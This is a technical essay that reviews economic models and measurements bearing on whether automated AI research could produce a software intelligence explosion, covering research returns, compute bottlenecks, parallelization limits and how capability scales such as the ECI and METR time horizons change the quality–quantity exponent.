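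A larger concern is that METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, not to represent the mix of work researchers do. The tasks have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. METR rates each task on sixteen features that make real work messy, and the average task has 3.2 of them. If research contains more long, poorly defined work than the test suite does, each doubling of the horizon automates less than 60% of what remains.

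The sharp cutoff at the horizon is also a simplification. Tadepalli supports it with an earlier model by Ord, in which an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time. In that model, a system that completes 50% of tasks at its horizon would complete 71% of tasks half as long and 25% of tasks twice as long. The choice of a 50% success rate matters less, because only the growth rate enters the calculation, and METR's researchers found the same doubling time for horizons at 50% and 80%.

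### Estimates of efficiency and capability returns

Tadepalli calculates each return by dividing a rate of progress by the growth rate of research labour. He measures research labour by the number of staff at leading laboratories, which has grown by about 0.86 a year in natural logarithms, or 2.4-fold. He pools four estimates to put efficiency growth at 0.92 a year, so efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing.

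For capability, he uses METR's finding that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. He attributes 46% of this to software and the rest to growth in training compute, which would stop if hardware were fixed. Multiplying the software part of the growth rate by k gives the rate at which software shrinks the human-only share, about 1.16 a year. Dividing that by 1 − σ and by the growth rate of research labour gives capability returns of about 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

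He varies all six inputs in 200,000 simulated draws:

| | Baseline | Median | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of draws. Only the capability condition holds in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion.

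The median for capability returns is well below the baseline because the baseline values of k and σ are high within their ranges. Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks. Tadepalli takes the baseline value of σ, 0.61, from Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, and lets σ vary from 0 to 0.83. With σ = 0 and the other inputs at their baselines, capability returns fall to about 1.35. Lowering k to 0.52 as well reduces them to about 0.54, and the condition fails.

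Efficiency returns are the smaller of the two in 80% of draws. Tadepalli trusts this result more than the 49%, because it depends on which return is lower and not on whether either is above 1. He suggests that policymakers who want to slow AI progress should focus on efficiency. At the baseline, lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out an explosion in his model, but that figure is of little practical use because the interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

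In the baseline, the share of work that only people can do shrinks at 1.16 a year, while AI labour grows at 0.92. If this continues, α eventually passes X/(H + X), and research labour becomes H + X. This matters for γ because Tadepalli's model then behaves like the copies-only model, in which automating more tasks is worth no extra copies.

### What the calibration leaves out

Tadepalli's model includes the inference compute that runs AI researchers, but not the compute they need for experiments. He calls experimental compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, and a shortage of it could stop acceleration even if both his conditions hold. He describes the paper as a theory of what AI labour can contribute.

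The model also omits superhuman research judgement. It defines capability as the share of human tasks that AI can do, so an AI that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as more efficient at that task. Other forecasts give such judgement a large role. The omission matters a great deal for γ because extra copies seem least able to replace this kind of capability.

In the model, AI also never does all the research, because 1 − α shrinks but never reaches zero. Tadepalli says the model is therefore unsuitable for studying full automation, which some experts expect within a few years. For the period before full automation, the main weakness is the data. His main estimate of efficiency growth covers April 2024 to November 2025, while his figures for research labour go back to late 2022.

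### Limits on parallel work

Even if AI could do every research task, a laboratory might be unable to use all the AI's copies at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects, as Ho and Whitfill do, that standard models put no limit on parallel research. His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

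A λ below 1 does not set such a limit. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, adds a separate ceiling based on parallelization technology, his term for the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as Anthropic's system for running teams of agents. If P is the most research labour that current methods can use at once, the smaller of E and P replaces E in the equation for software progress.

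The effect on an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly P grows. If P keeps pace with research labour, the usual results hold. If P grows more slowly than research labour but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r below 1 therefore still rules out an explosion when hardware and human labour are fixed, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one.

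Trammell identifies two reasons for the ceiling. Some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI systems may be much better at this than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects this could bring a large one-time jump in P, but not remove the ceiling.

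Copies of today's AI models share the same blind spots. Trammell compares them to a hundred Einsteins, who might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to overcome this eventually, since they can alter neural networks far more easily than human brains. AI teams could then become more diverse than human ones.

Once E exceeds P, another copy adds nothing. Greater capability could still help if it means choosing better experiments and needing fewer rounds of them, in which case a capability gain is worth more than any number of additional copies. Trammell treats growing intelligence as a separate way for AI to speed up research. But if a stronger model only does the same work faster on tasks that must wait for experiments, it may face the same limit.

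Trammell proposes giving the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of AI agents and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would distinguish the losses due to parallel work from the effect of ideas becoming harder to find. Repeating the experiment with a stronger model would show whether any number of weaker agents can match it and, if so, how many are needed.

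### Whether labour can replace experimental compute

Whitfill and Wu try to measure the bottleneck that Tadepalli leaves out. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, they estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If the elasticity is above 1, abundant AI labour can make up for limited compute, and acceleration requires only r > 1. If it is below 1, fixed compute limits how much research labour can achieve. Acceleration then requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

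The elasticity estimate comes from how firms respond to prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a firm that can easily replace labour with compute buys much more compute per employee. Across 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.58% rise in research compute per employee. The elasticity is therefore 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes labour and compute good substitutes.

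But experiments may have to grow with the largest models, so Whitfill and Wu run a second version of the analysis. It counts how many experiments a firm could afford at close to the size of the largest training runs. The elasticity falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour would bring no progress without more of these experiments.

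The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. They also lack separate data on research compute, so they assume it was always one-third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the −0.10 could be badly wrong because this assumption effectively holds the number of frontier experiments constant.

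Later evidence suggests a very different ratio. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the other 90% going to experiments. Assuming the wrong ratio would not bias the elasticity if the true ratio had stayed constant across firms and years, but nobody has shown that it did.

Neither estimate directly measures the value of capability, because Whitfill and Wu treat all workers as equally good. Better researchers could need fewer large experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a firm that can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many with the same compute, but they hold the ability to learn from smaller experiments fixed. If more capable AI improved this ability, capability could relieve a shortage of compute in a way that extra copies of a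 weaker model could not.

Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, similarly argues that economists' estimates for other industries measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. He also doubts that frontier experiments are essential, since algorithms have kept improving while the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen.

A commenter on Davidson's essay questions the equation by imagining that only one person, Bob, worked on AI, with today's compute. With typical values, the equation would predict that billions of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about four times faster than Bob. Today's laboratories already progress much faster than he could. The result depends heavily on whether labour or compute is already scarce at the starting point, which Whitfill and Wu's elasticities alone do not establish.

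### When a constant exponent is good enough

A constant γ can be a reasonable approximation for small changes. In Tadepalli's model, we can measure capability as the inverse of the share of tasks that only humans can do, so that halving this share doubles capability. If AI can do 90% of tasks, there are 100 units of AI labour per human researcher, and σ = 0.61, then a very small gain in capability is worth the same as if γ were 1.04. The table compares the predictions of this constant exponent with those of the full model for larger gains.

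| Share of tasks AI can do | Increase in copies that is equally useful, with γ = 1.04 | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 1.26-fold | 1.23-fold |
| 95% | 2.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 99% | 11-fold | 1.9-fold |

The approximation works well for the first step but badly for the last. It also depends on the number of copies. With 200 units of AI labour per human instead of 100, the γ for small gains at 90% rises from 1.04 to 1.8. This γ would stay roughly constant only if AI labour and the ceiling on research labour grew at similar rates. In Tadepalli's baseline, the ceiling grows about three times as fast.

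Cunningham and colleagues likewise allow their elasticities to change over time, so acceleration could be temporary. A constant exponent estimated today could correctly predict the start of the acceleration but be of little use in predicting how long it would last.

Davidson is more optimistic about how widely such approximations apply. He thinks the elasticity between labour and experimental compute is probably between 0.83 and 1, and that predictions across this range barely differ until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. At an elasticity of 1, labour and compute each have a constant exponent.

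His own formula suggests a narrower range. If labour and compute start with equal weight, as he assumes, ten times as much labour speeds up progress 2.8-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 3.2-fold at an elasticity of 1, where the exponent is constant. With a hundred times as much labour, the figures are 6 and 10. With a thousand times as much, they are 10 and 32, so the constant exponent overstates the speed of progress by a factor of three.

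## How the capability scale changes the exponent

Even when a constant γ is a good approximation, its size depends on the scale we use for capability. Suppose, for illustration only, that one copy of GPT-5 does as much research as 100 copies of GPT-4. In a table from January, METR (2026) gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes, which is 61 times as long. Solving 61^γ = 100 gives γ = 1.12. On the ECI, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150, which is 1.19 times as high, so γ has to be 26. If we subtract 100 from every ECI score, γ falls to 7.

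These exponents all describe the same exchange rate between the same two models, so γ = 26 in one paper may be fully consistent with γ = 1.1 in another.

### Converting between scales

The exponent γ is the percentage rise in equivalent copies that corresponds to a 1% rise in the capability score. If a model's score on a new scale rises by m% when its old score rises by 1%, the new exponent is γ/m, because the same γ% gain in equivalent copies now goes with an m% rise in the score.

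Multiplying every score by a constant leaves γ unchanged. A 1% rise in q is also a 1% rise in 60q, so γ is the same whether we give time horizons in minutes or seconds.

Raising every score to the power a divides γ by a, since a 1% rise in q raises q^a by about a%. If we squared the time horizons, GPT-5's would be about 3,700 times GPT-4's, and γ would halve to 0.56.

Adding a constant c to every score q is a bigger problem, because an exponent γ that was constant on the original scale then varies with q. A 1% rise in q raises q + c by q/(q + c) percent, so the exponent becomes γ(q + c)/q. Suppose γ is 1 and we add 100 to every score. The exponent is now 11 for a model that used to score 10, 3 for one that used to score 50, and 1.1 for one that used to score 1,000. These are local exponents, which hold only for small changes around each score.

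### The ECI and its arbitrary zero

Adding a constant would not matter much if every capability scale had a natural zero, but the ECI has none. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare models with no benchmarks in common, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks.

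Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed this approach using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They point out that the scores do not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Doubling them all while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

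Epoch AI calls this scale arbitrary in its *FAQ* and says it may revisit the two anchors. If it had set them to 30 and 50, every score would be 100 points lower, and the γ in our example would be 7. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which makes γ about 9. A model whose capability is below WinoGrande's difficulty has a negative score on that scale, so we cannot apply a power law to it.

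Ratios of ECI scores therefore mean nothing, but differences do. GPT-5 is 24.2 points above GPT-4 wherever the scale starts. This calls for an exponential form:

E = N × exp(b × score)

Each extra point now multiplies the value of a copy by a constant factor, exp(b). Moving the scale's zero point multiplies every model's research labour by the same factor, which only changes the reference researcher we use as the unit. Doubling every score halves b. In our example, b is ln(100)/24.2 = 0.19, so each extra ECI point is worth as much as having 21% more copies.

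Cunningham and colleagues, who do call γ the "quality–quantity exponent", use this form by defining capability as e^ECI. Their γ is the b in the equation above, with inference compute in place of the number of copies. They give a range of 0.15 to 0.3. For a model that scores 150, this corresponds to a local exponent of 22.5 to 45 on the raw ECI, a range that includes 26.

The choice of form also affects predictions. Suppose a new model scores 24.2 points above GPT-5, repeating the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. All three forms fit GPT-4 and GPT-5 exactly, but one copy of the new model is worth 100 copies of GPT-5 with the exponential form, 50 with a power of the raw ECI, and 16 with a power of the ECI minus 100. Only the exponential prediction does not depend on where Epoch AI put the zero. It could still be wrong, because the way the index is built does not guarantee that a point is always worth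 the same proportional increase in copies.

### Time horizons

METR uses almost the same equation as Epoch AI. As METR (2026) sets it out in a March analysis of its own methods, a model's chance of completing a task is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, and h is the model's time horizon. The logarithm of h replaces capability, and the logarithm of t replaces difficulty. Because t is a length of time, nobody has to choose a zero. To find t, METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. It uses estimates where it has no reliable times. In the January suite, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

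A two-hour horizon is twice a one-hour horizon, but this ratio compares task lengths, not amounts of research. METR (2026) warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more work. Tadepalli tries to address this by converting horizons into a share of tasks.

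Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. A constant gap would not affect γ, because it multiplies every horizon by the same number, but a difference in growth rates would. If horizons on real research tasks take twice as long to double as METR's, γ on the real-world scale is twice as large. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is widening. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

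Using 80% horizons instead of 50% ones leaves γ unchanged if every model has the same slope in the equation above, because the 80% horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. METR normally fits a separate slope for each model, but in its March analysis a common slope gave the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit.

Revisions to the measurements can change γ too. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20%, from 214 minutes to 171, γ in our example would rise from 1.12 to 1.18.

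The choice of tasks has a larger effect. On METR's previous suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, a 26-fold difference that makes γ 1.42. Statistical error has an even larger effect. Pairing opposite ends of the 95% intervals in the January table gives values of γ from 0.81 to 1.63. This range probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because the models attempt the same tasks, so their errors are correlated.

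Stronger models are harder to place on the scale. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January suite. METR changed the suite again in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. An exponent on this scale therefore needs to be reported with the version of the suite used.

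Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with their capability score (R² = 0.85). Assuming a constant b on the ECI is therefore nearly the same as assuming a constant γ on the time horizon. The conversion between the two scales is less stable. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, each doubling of the horizon corresponded to about 5 points. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 implies 5.2 points per doubling on METR's older suite but 4.1 on the January 2026 suite.

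### Effective training compute

Training compute is a count of arithmetic operations, so it has a true zero and its ratios are meaningful. The same goes for effective training compute. A model with ten times the effective training compute of another is as capable as the weaker model would have been with ten times as many operations and no change in algorithms.

Ho and colleagues estimate the gain from better algorithms indirectly, because nobody observes it directly. They first measure how much capability rises with training compute within each of three model families (Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), whose members share a training recipe. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 units on their capability scale. They then use this slope to remove the effect of compute from the progress of frontier models, which leaves a gain of 0.297 units a year from better algorithms.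 Achieving the same gain with compute alone would require multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

Algorithms therefore multiply effective compute by a factor of about six each year, but the estimates for individual families range from 1 to 50. They vary this much mainly because the slope is in the denominator of an exponent, so a small error in it has a large effect.

This method also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Gundlach and others, who estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining is 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If so, the measured gain depends on the amount of compute at which we compare the algorithms.

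Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is min(A, T) × T instead of the usual A × T, where T is training compute. If T stays at 100 while A rises from 10 to 1,000, capability rises 100-fold under the usual formula but only tenfold in their example, because better algorithms stop helping once A reaches 100.

### Accuracy, log-odds and benchmark ceilings

Researchers who have only benchmark results often normalise them. Scaling the results so that the weakest model gets 0 and the strongest gets 1 works badly with a power law, because it subtracts the weakest model's score from all the others. The weakest model then has a capability of 0, so under the power law no number of copies of it can do any research. γ also depends on the weakest model's score. For GPT-4 and GPT-5, γ is 7 if the weakest model in the study has an ECI of 100, and 2.8 if it has an ECI of 120.

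Another common method is to subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the models' scores are spread. Models below the average get negative scores, so we need the exponential form, and b measures the value of a gain of one standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 10 ECI points, that gain is worth 6.7 times as many copies in our example. If another study includes more old models and has a standard deviation of 15 points, the gain is worth 17 times as many. The two studies would report different results although capability and copies trade off in the same way.

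Accuracy has a real zero, but it cannot exceed 100%, so γ can rise sharply near the top of the scale. Suppose raising accuracy from 50% to 90% is worth ten times as many copies, and raising it from 90% to 99% is worth another factor of ten. Then γ is 3.9 between 50% and 90% but 24 between 90% and 99%.

We can largely avoid this by using the odds, which are the number of right answers for each wrong one. They rise from 1 to 9 to 99, and γ stays close to 1 throughout. The logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, has no upper or lower limit and suits the exponential form.

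If scores follow Epoch AI's equation, the log-odds on a benchmark are a linear function of the ECI, with a slope that differs between benchmarks. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, are equally difficult on Epoch AI's scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. With b = 0.19, the exponent on the odds is 2.4 for WeirdML and 0.9 for ARC-AGI, so we have to convert even log-odds before comparing them across benchmarks.

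Log-odds also become unreliable near a benchmark's ceiling. On a test with 100 questions, one extra mistake takes a model from 99% to 98% and roughly halves its odds. A perfect score has infinite odds. Epoch AI deals with this by capping scores at 99.9%, and it includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

Errors in the benchmark can put the highest achievable score below 100%. Suppose 5% of the questions have a wrong answer in the key, so a perfect model scores 95%. Two models that solve 90% and 99% of the sound questions will score 85.5% and about 94%. Their odds of a correct answer will then differ by a factor of 2.7 instead of 11. If the stronger model is worth ten copies of the weaker one, the estimate of γ is 2.3 instead of 0.96. Calculating the odds with the true ceiling in place of 100% would correct this, but researchers seldom know it.

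### What a change of scale leaves alone

An exchange rate between two named models on a stated task does not depend on a capability scale. If one copy of GPT-5 does the work of 100 copies of GPT-4 on that task, the ratio stays the same even if Epoch AI or METR revises its scores.

The product γ g_q also stays the same, because it is the growth in research labour that comes from capability. GPT-5 came out about 2.4 years after GPT-4, so in our example capability multiplies each copy's work by 6.8 a year, a growth rate of 1.92 in natural logarithms. This is an exponent of 1.12 times a growth rate of 1.71 on METR's scale, or 26.2 times 0.073 on the raw ECI. For the same reason, Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration does not depend on the choice of scale.

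This works only if the exponent and the rise in capability come from the same scale. If we took γ = 1.42 from METR's older suite and applied it to the 61-fold rise in the January table, we would conclude that GPT-5 was worth about 340 copies of GPT-4 instead of 100.

### A common unit

Studies rarely compare the same two models, so we need a common unit for their estimates. We can use 10^γ, the number of copies of a model that match one copy of a model trained with ten times the effective compute. This is 3.2 copies if γ = 0.5, 10 if γ = 1 and 100 if γ = 2. This unit is convenient because ratios of effective compute have a clear meaning, and because γ on this scale can be combined with most estimates of r for AI without conversion.

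The weakness of this unit is that effective training compute is itself an estimate. Converting a result from the ECI depends on how many points a tenfold increase in effective compute adds. Cunningham and colleagues' regression across models implies about 15 points. GPT-5 then has 41 times the effective compute of GPT-4, and our assumed exchange rate becomes 17 copies per tenfold increase. With Ho and colleagues' average slope for the LLaMA families, GPT-5 has about 520 times the effective compute of GPT-4, and the same exchange rate becomes only 5.5 copies per tenfold increase.

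One argument for the LLaMA slope is that newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so comparing models of different ages can credit compute with gains that came from algorithms. But the LLaMA slope comes from only twelve models, and results differ across the three families. Any estimate in the common unit should therefore come with the original exchange rate and the slope used to convert it, so that readers can redo the conversion when better measurements of effective compute appear.

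## Estimates from trading training compute against inference compute

Researchers can measure an exchange rate by giving a weaker model more inference compute until it scores as well as a stronger one. Doing this for many models lets them plot the combinations of training and inference compute that reach the same score, and the slope of the line on logarithmic axes gives γ. If a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 15 times as much inference compute to reach the score, then 10^γ = 15 and γ is 1.18. Among models in a family that share the same algorithms, effective training compute rises by the same factor as training compute, so the result is already in the common unit.

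Counting attempts or tokens gives the gross exponent, and counting computation gives the net one. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), an Epoch AI report, found that the computation for a single inference is usually close to the square root of the training computation. That agrees with κ = 0.5, so for language models we can add 0.5 to a net exponent to get the gross one.

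### Copies and longer thinking

Extra inference compute can be used for more attempts at a problem or for longer thinking. In repeated sampling, a model starts the same problem from scratch many times, which is equivalent to many copies working independently. In a search or a long chain of reasoning, later steps build on earlier ones, so the extra compute is equivalent to one copy working for longer. Models of AI research mostly require the exchange rate between training compute and the number of copies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, assumes that extra inference compute runs more AI researchers and leaves the compute for each one unchanged.

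An exponent measured by letting models think longer is probably too low when the extra inference compute is used to run more copies instead. On Forethought's median assumptions, making researchers think 30 times faster is as useful as having about 290 times as many researchers, and 290 is 30 to the power of 1.67. If longer thinking is as useful as faster thinking, an exponent of 1.2 measured with longer thinking becomes 1.2 × 1.67, or about 2.0, for copies. This conversion depends on how much researchers duplicate each other's work, so it may not apply to other tasks.

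### A worked example with repeated attempts

Suppose a weak model solves a task in 5% of attempts and a strong model in 40%. Suppose also that attempts are independent and a perfect checker identifies the right answers. The chance that at least one of k weak attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^k, which reaches 40% when k is about 10. If the strong model has ten times the effective training compute, γ is 1.0.

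The exchange rate stays at ten weak-model attempts per strong-model attempt even when the strong model gets several tries. Five attempts by the strong model succeed 92% of the time, as do fifty by the weak model.

A laboratory with many such tasks could instead give each copy a different one. The strong copy then solves 0.4 tasks on average and each weak copy 0.05, so eight weak copies match the strong one. The two counts differ more when the strong model is reliable. If it succeeds 95% of the time, matching it on one task takes 58 weak attempts, but matching its output across many tasks takes only 19 weak copies. The same pair of models then has a γ of 1.8 for a laboratory stuck on one critical problem and 1.3 for a laboratory with many equally useful problems.

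If half of the tasks are impossible for the weak model and it solves the others in 10% of attempts, its average is still 5%, but it now needs about 15 attempts per task to solve 40% of all tasks, and γ rises to 1.2. If 70% of the tasks are impossible and it solves the rest in about 17% of attempts, its average is again 5%, but it can never solve more than 30% of the tasks, so no number of copies can match one attempt by the strong model. This illustrates Tadepalli's objection to a constant γ, and the problem cannot be detected from the average success rate alone.

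### Board games

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones used the equal-performance method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 agents with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself and uses a tree search to look ahead. The agents' neural networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against each other.

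On the 9×9 board, Jones varied the search during play from 1 to 512 nodes, each requiring one use of the network. Every tenfold increase in training compute cut the compute needed during play for the same performance by a factor of about 15, until the search reached a single node. The net exponent is therefore about 1.2 when one player thinks for longer.

Jones had expected compute during play to be much cheaper than compute during training. He attributes the near-equal exchange to search having to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. He also noticed that an agent with twice as much training compute as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew random numbers, with twice the compute giving twice as many draws, and the highest number won. In that toy game, doubling one player's compute is equivalent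 to adding one copy of that player, so γ is 1. Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

No single exponent describes Hex at every level of play. When Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the experiment, they found that a tenfold increase in training compute replaced a roughly 40-fold increase in inference compute among weak agents, while among strong agents a 40-fold increase in training compute replaced only a 13-fold increase. Near perfect play, larger networks alone could not close the last gap, and the agents also needed more search. At that level capability cannot replace inference compute, which is the reverse of the problem in the worked example.

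### Programming contests

Villalobos and Atkinson also fitted curves to results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. AlphaCode generates many candidate programs for each problem. It can test them all under one scoring rule, but has to filter them and submit only ten under another.

With unlimited tests, a 100-fold increase in training compute had the same effect at low accuracy as a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in inference compute. Near perfect accuracy, a 10,000-fold increase in training compute had the same effect as a millionfold increase in inference compute. With ten submissions, the tradeoff extended over only a tenfold increase in training compute, which had the same effect as using 28 times as much inference compute.

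The exponents are fairly similar, at 1.5 to 2 with unlimited tests and 1.45 with ten submissions, but the ranges differ more. With ten submissions, extra attempts stop helping once they have made up for a tenfold difference in training. With unlimited tests, they can make up for a thousandfold difference or more, although Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in that figure because they extrapolated their curve over twice the range of the data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, Google's Minerva model stopped improving even with unlimited checking.

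They estimate that, for most language tasks, 10 to 100 times as much inference compute can replace a tenfold increase in training compute, a net exponent of 1 to 2. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) reduces this work to the rule that doubling training compute makes up for halving inference compute, which gives a net exponent of 1, the bottom of that range.

Some techniques in the same report do not measure γ, because they let a laboratory run more copies without making each copy more capable. Developers can train a small model on more data than usual until it matches a larger one, which takes up to 16 times as much training compute and cuts the compute needed to run each copy to a fifth. They can also prune a trained network by removing its least important connections. These methods show how much compute a laboratory needs to add copies, but not how much a more capable copy is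 worth.

### Repeated sampling from language models

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran the repeated-attempts experiment on two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F), programming contests (CodeContests) and real software problems (SWE-bench Lite). They tested models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia families, plus a coding model from DeepSeek. Each model made up to 10,000 attempts per problem, or 250 on SWE-bench Lite. Brown and colleagues recorded coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves.

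DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Five attempts by DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% and cost less than a quarter as much as one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 26.7%.

But copies added much less than average success rates would suggest. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the programming problems with a single attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had been equally hard for it, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86%. The Pythia models solved none, even with 10,000 attempts, probably because their training data contained less code. These results therefore give no finite estimate of how many Pythia copies equal one attempt by Gemma.

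Within a model family, the coverage curves had similar shapes but different starting points. When Brown and colleagues plotted them against the logarithm of the number of attempts, they could slide one curve sideways until it roughly covered another. This supports the equation E = N × q^γ, because one attempt by the stronger model is then worth about the same number of attempts by the weaker model at every level of coverage. However, γ could still differ between pairs of models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives related evidence, deriving the same form for benchmark performance as a function of log training compute and of log inference compute. But it also notes that Elo ratings, which compare models in head-to-head contests, do not keep rising with inference compute. On such a measure, no amount of extra inference compute would let a weak model match a strong enough one.

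Brown and colleagues' comparison of two Llama 3 models bounds the exponent, though they do not report one. The 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly nine times as much compute per token as the 8-billion-parameter model. If both were trained on the same amount of data, it also took about nine times as much compute to train. For the same inference compute, the smaller model always solved more of the mathematics and formal proof problems. One attempt by the larger model was therefore worth fewer than nine by the smaller one, so the gross exponent was below 1. In programming contests the larger model almost always did better, so the exponent was above 1.

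*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits Snell and colleagues (2024) with showing that allocating inference compute well can let smaller models outperform larger ones on difficult reasoning tasks. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), smaller models that use more tokens can also beat larger ones on a fixed inference budget. Such rankings put an upper limit on γ but don't determine its value.

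### Comparing the exponents

A more recent comparison uses GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a model scores 70% with 111,300 tokens, and a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 1.6 million for the same score. MIRI describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but its token counts differ only 14-fold, which makes γ 1.16. The comparison groups models by training compute, so differences in their algorithms may affect the result.

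The table shows these results as net and gross exponents. The conversion is based on an assumed κ of 0.5 for language models, except for the Llama 3 pair, where equal training data would make κ = 1.

| Task | Extra inference compute pays for | Net exponent | Gross exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, original estimate | Longer search | 1.2 | – |
| Hex, weak agents | Longer search | 1.6 | – |
| Hex, strong agents | Longer search | 0.7 | – |
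| Programming contests, AlphaCode, unlimited tests | Attempts | 1.5–2.0 | 2.0–2.5 |
| Programming contests, AlphaCode, ten submissions | Attempts | 1.45 | 1.95 |
| Programming contests, Llama 3 | Attempts | Above 0 | Above 1 |
| Mathematics and formal proofs, Llama 3 | Attempts | Below 0 | Below 1 |
| Science questions | More tokens | 0.7 | 1.2 |

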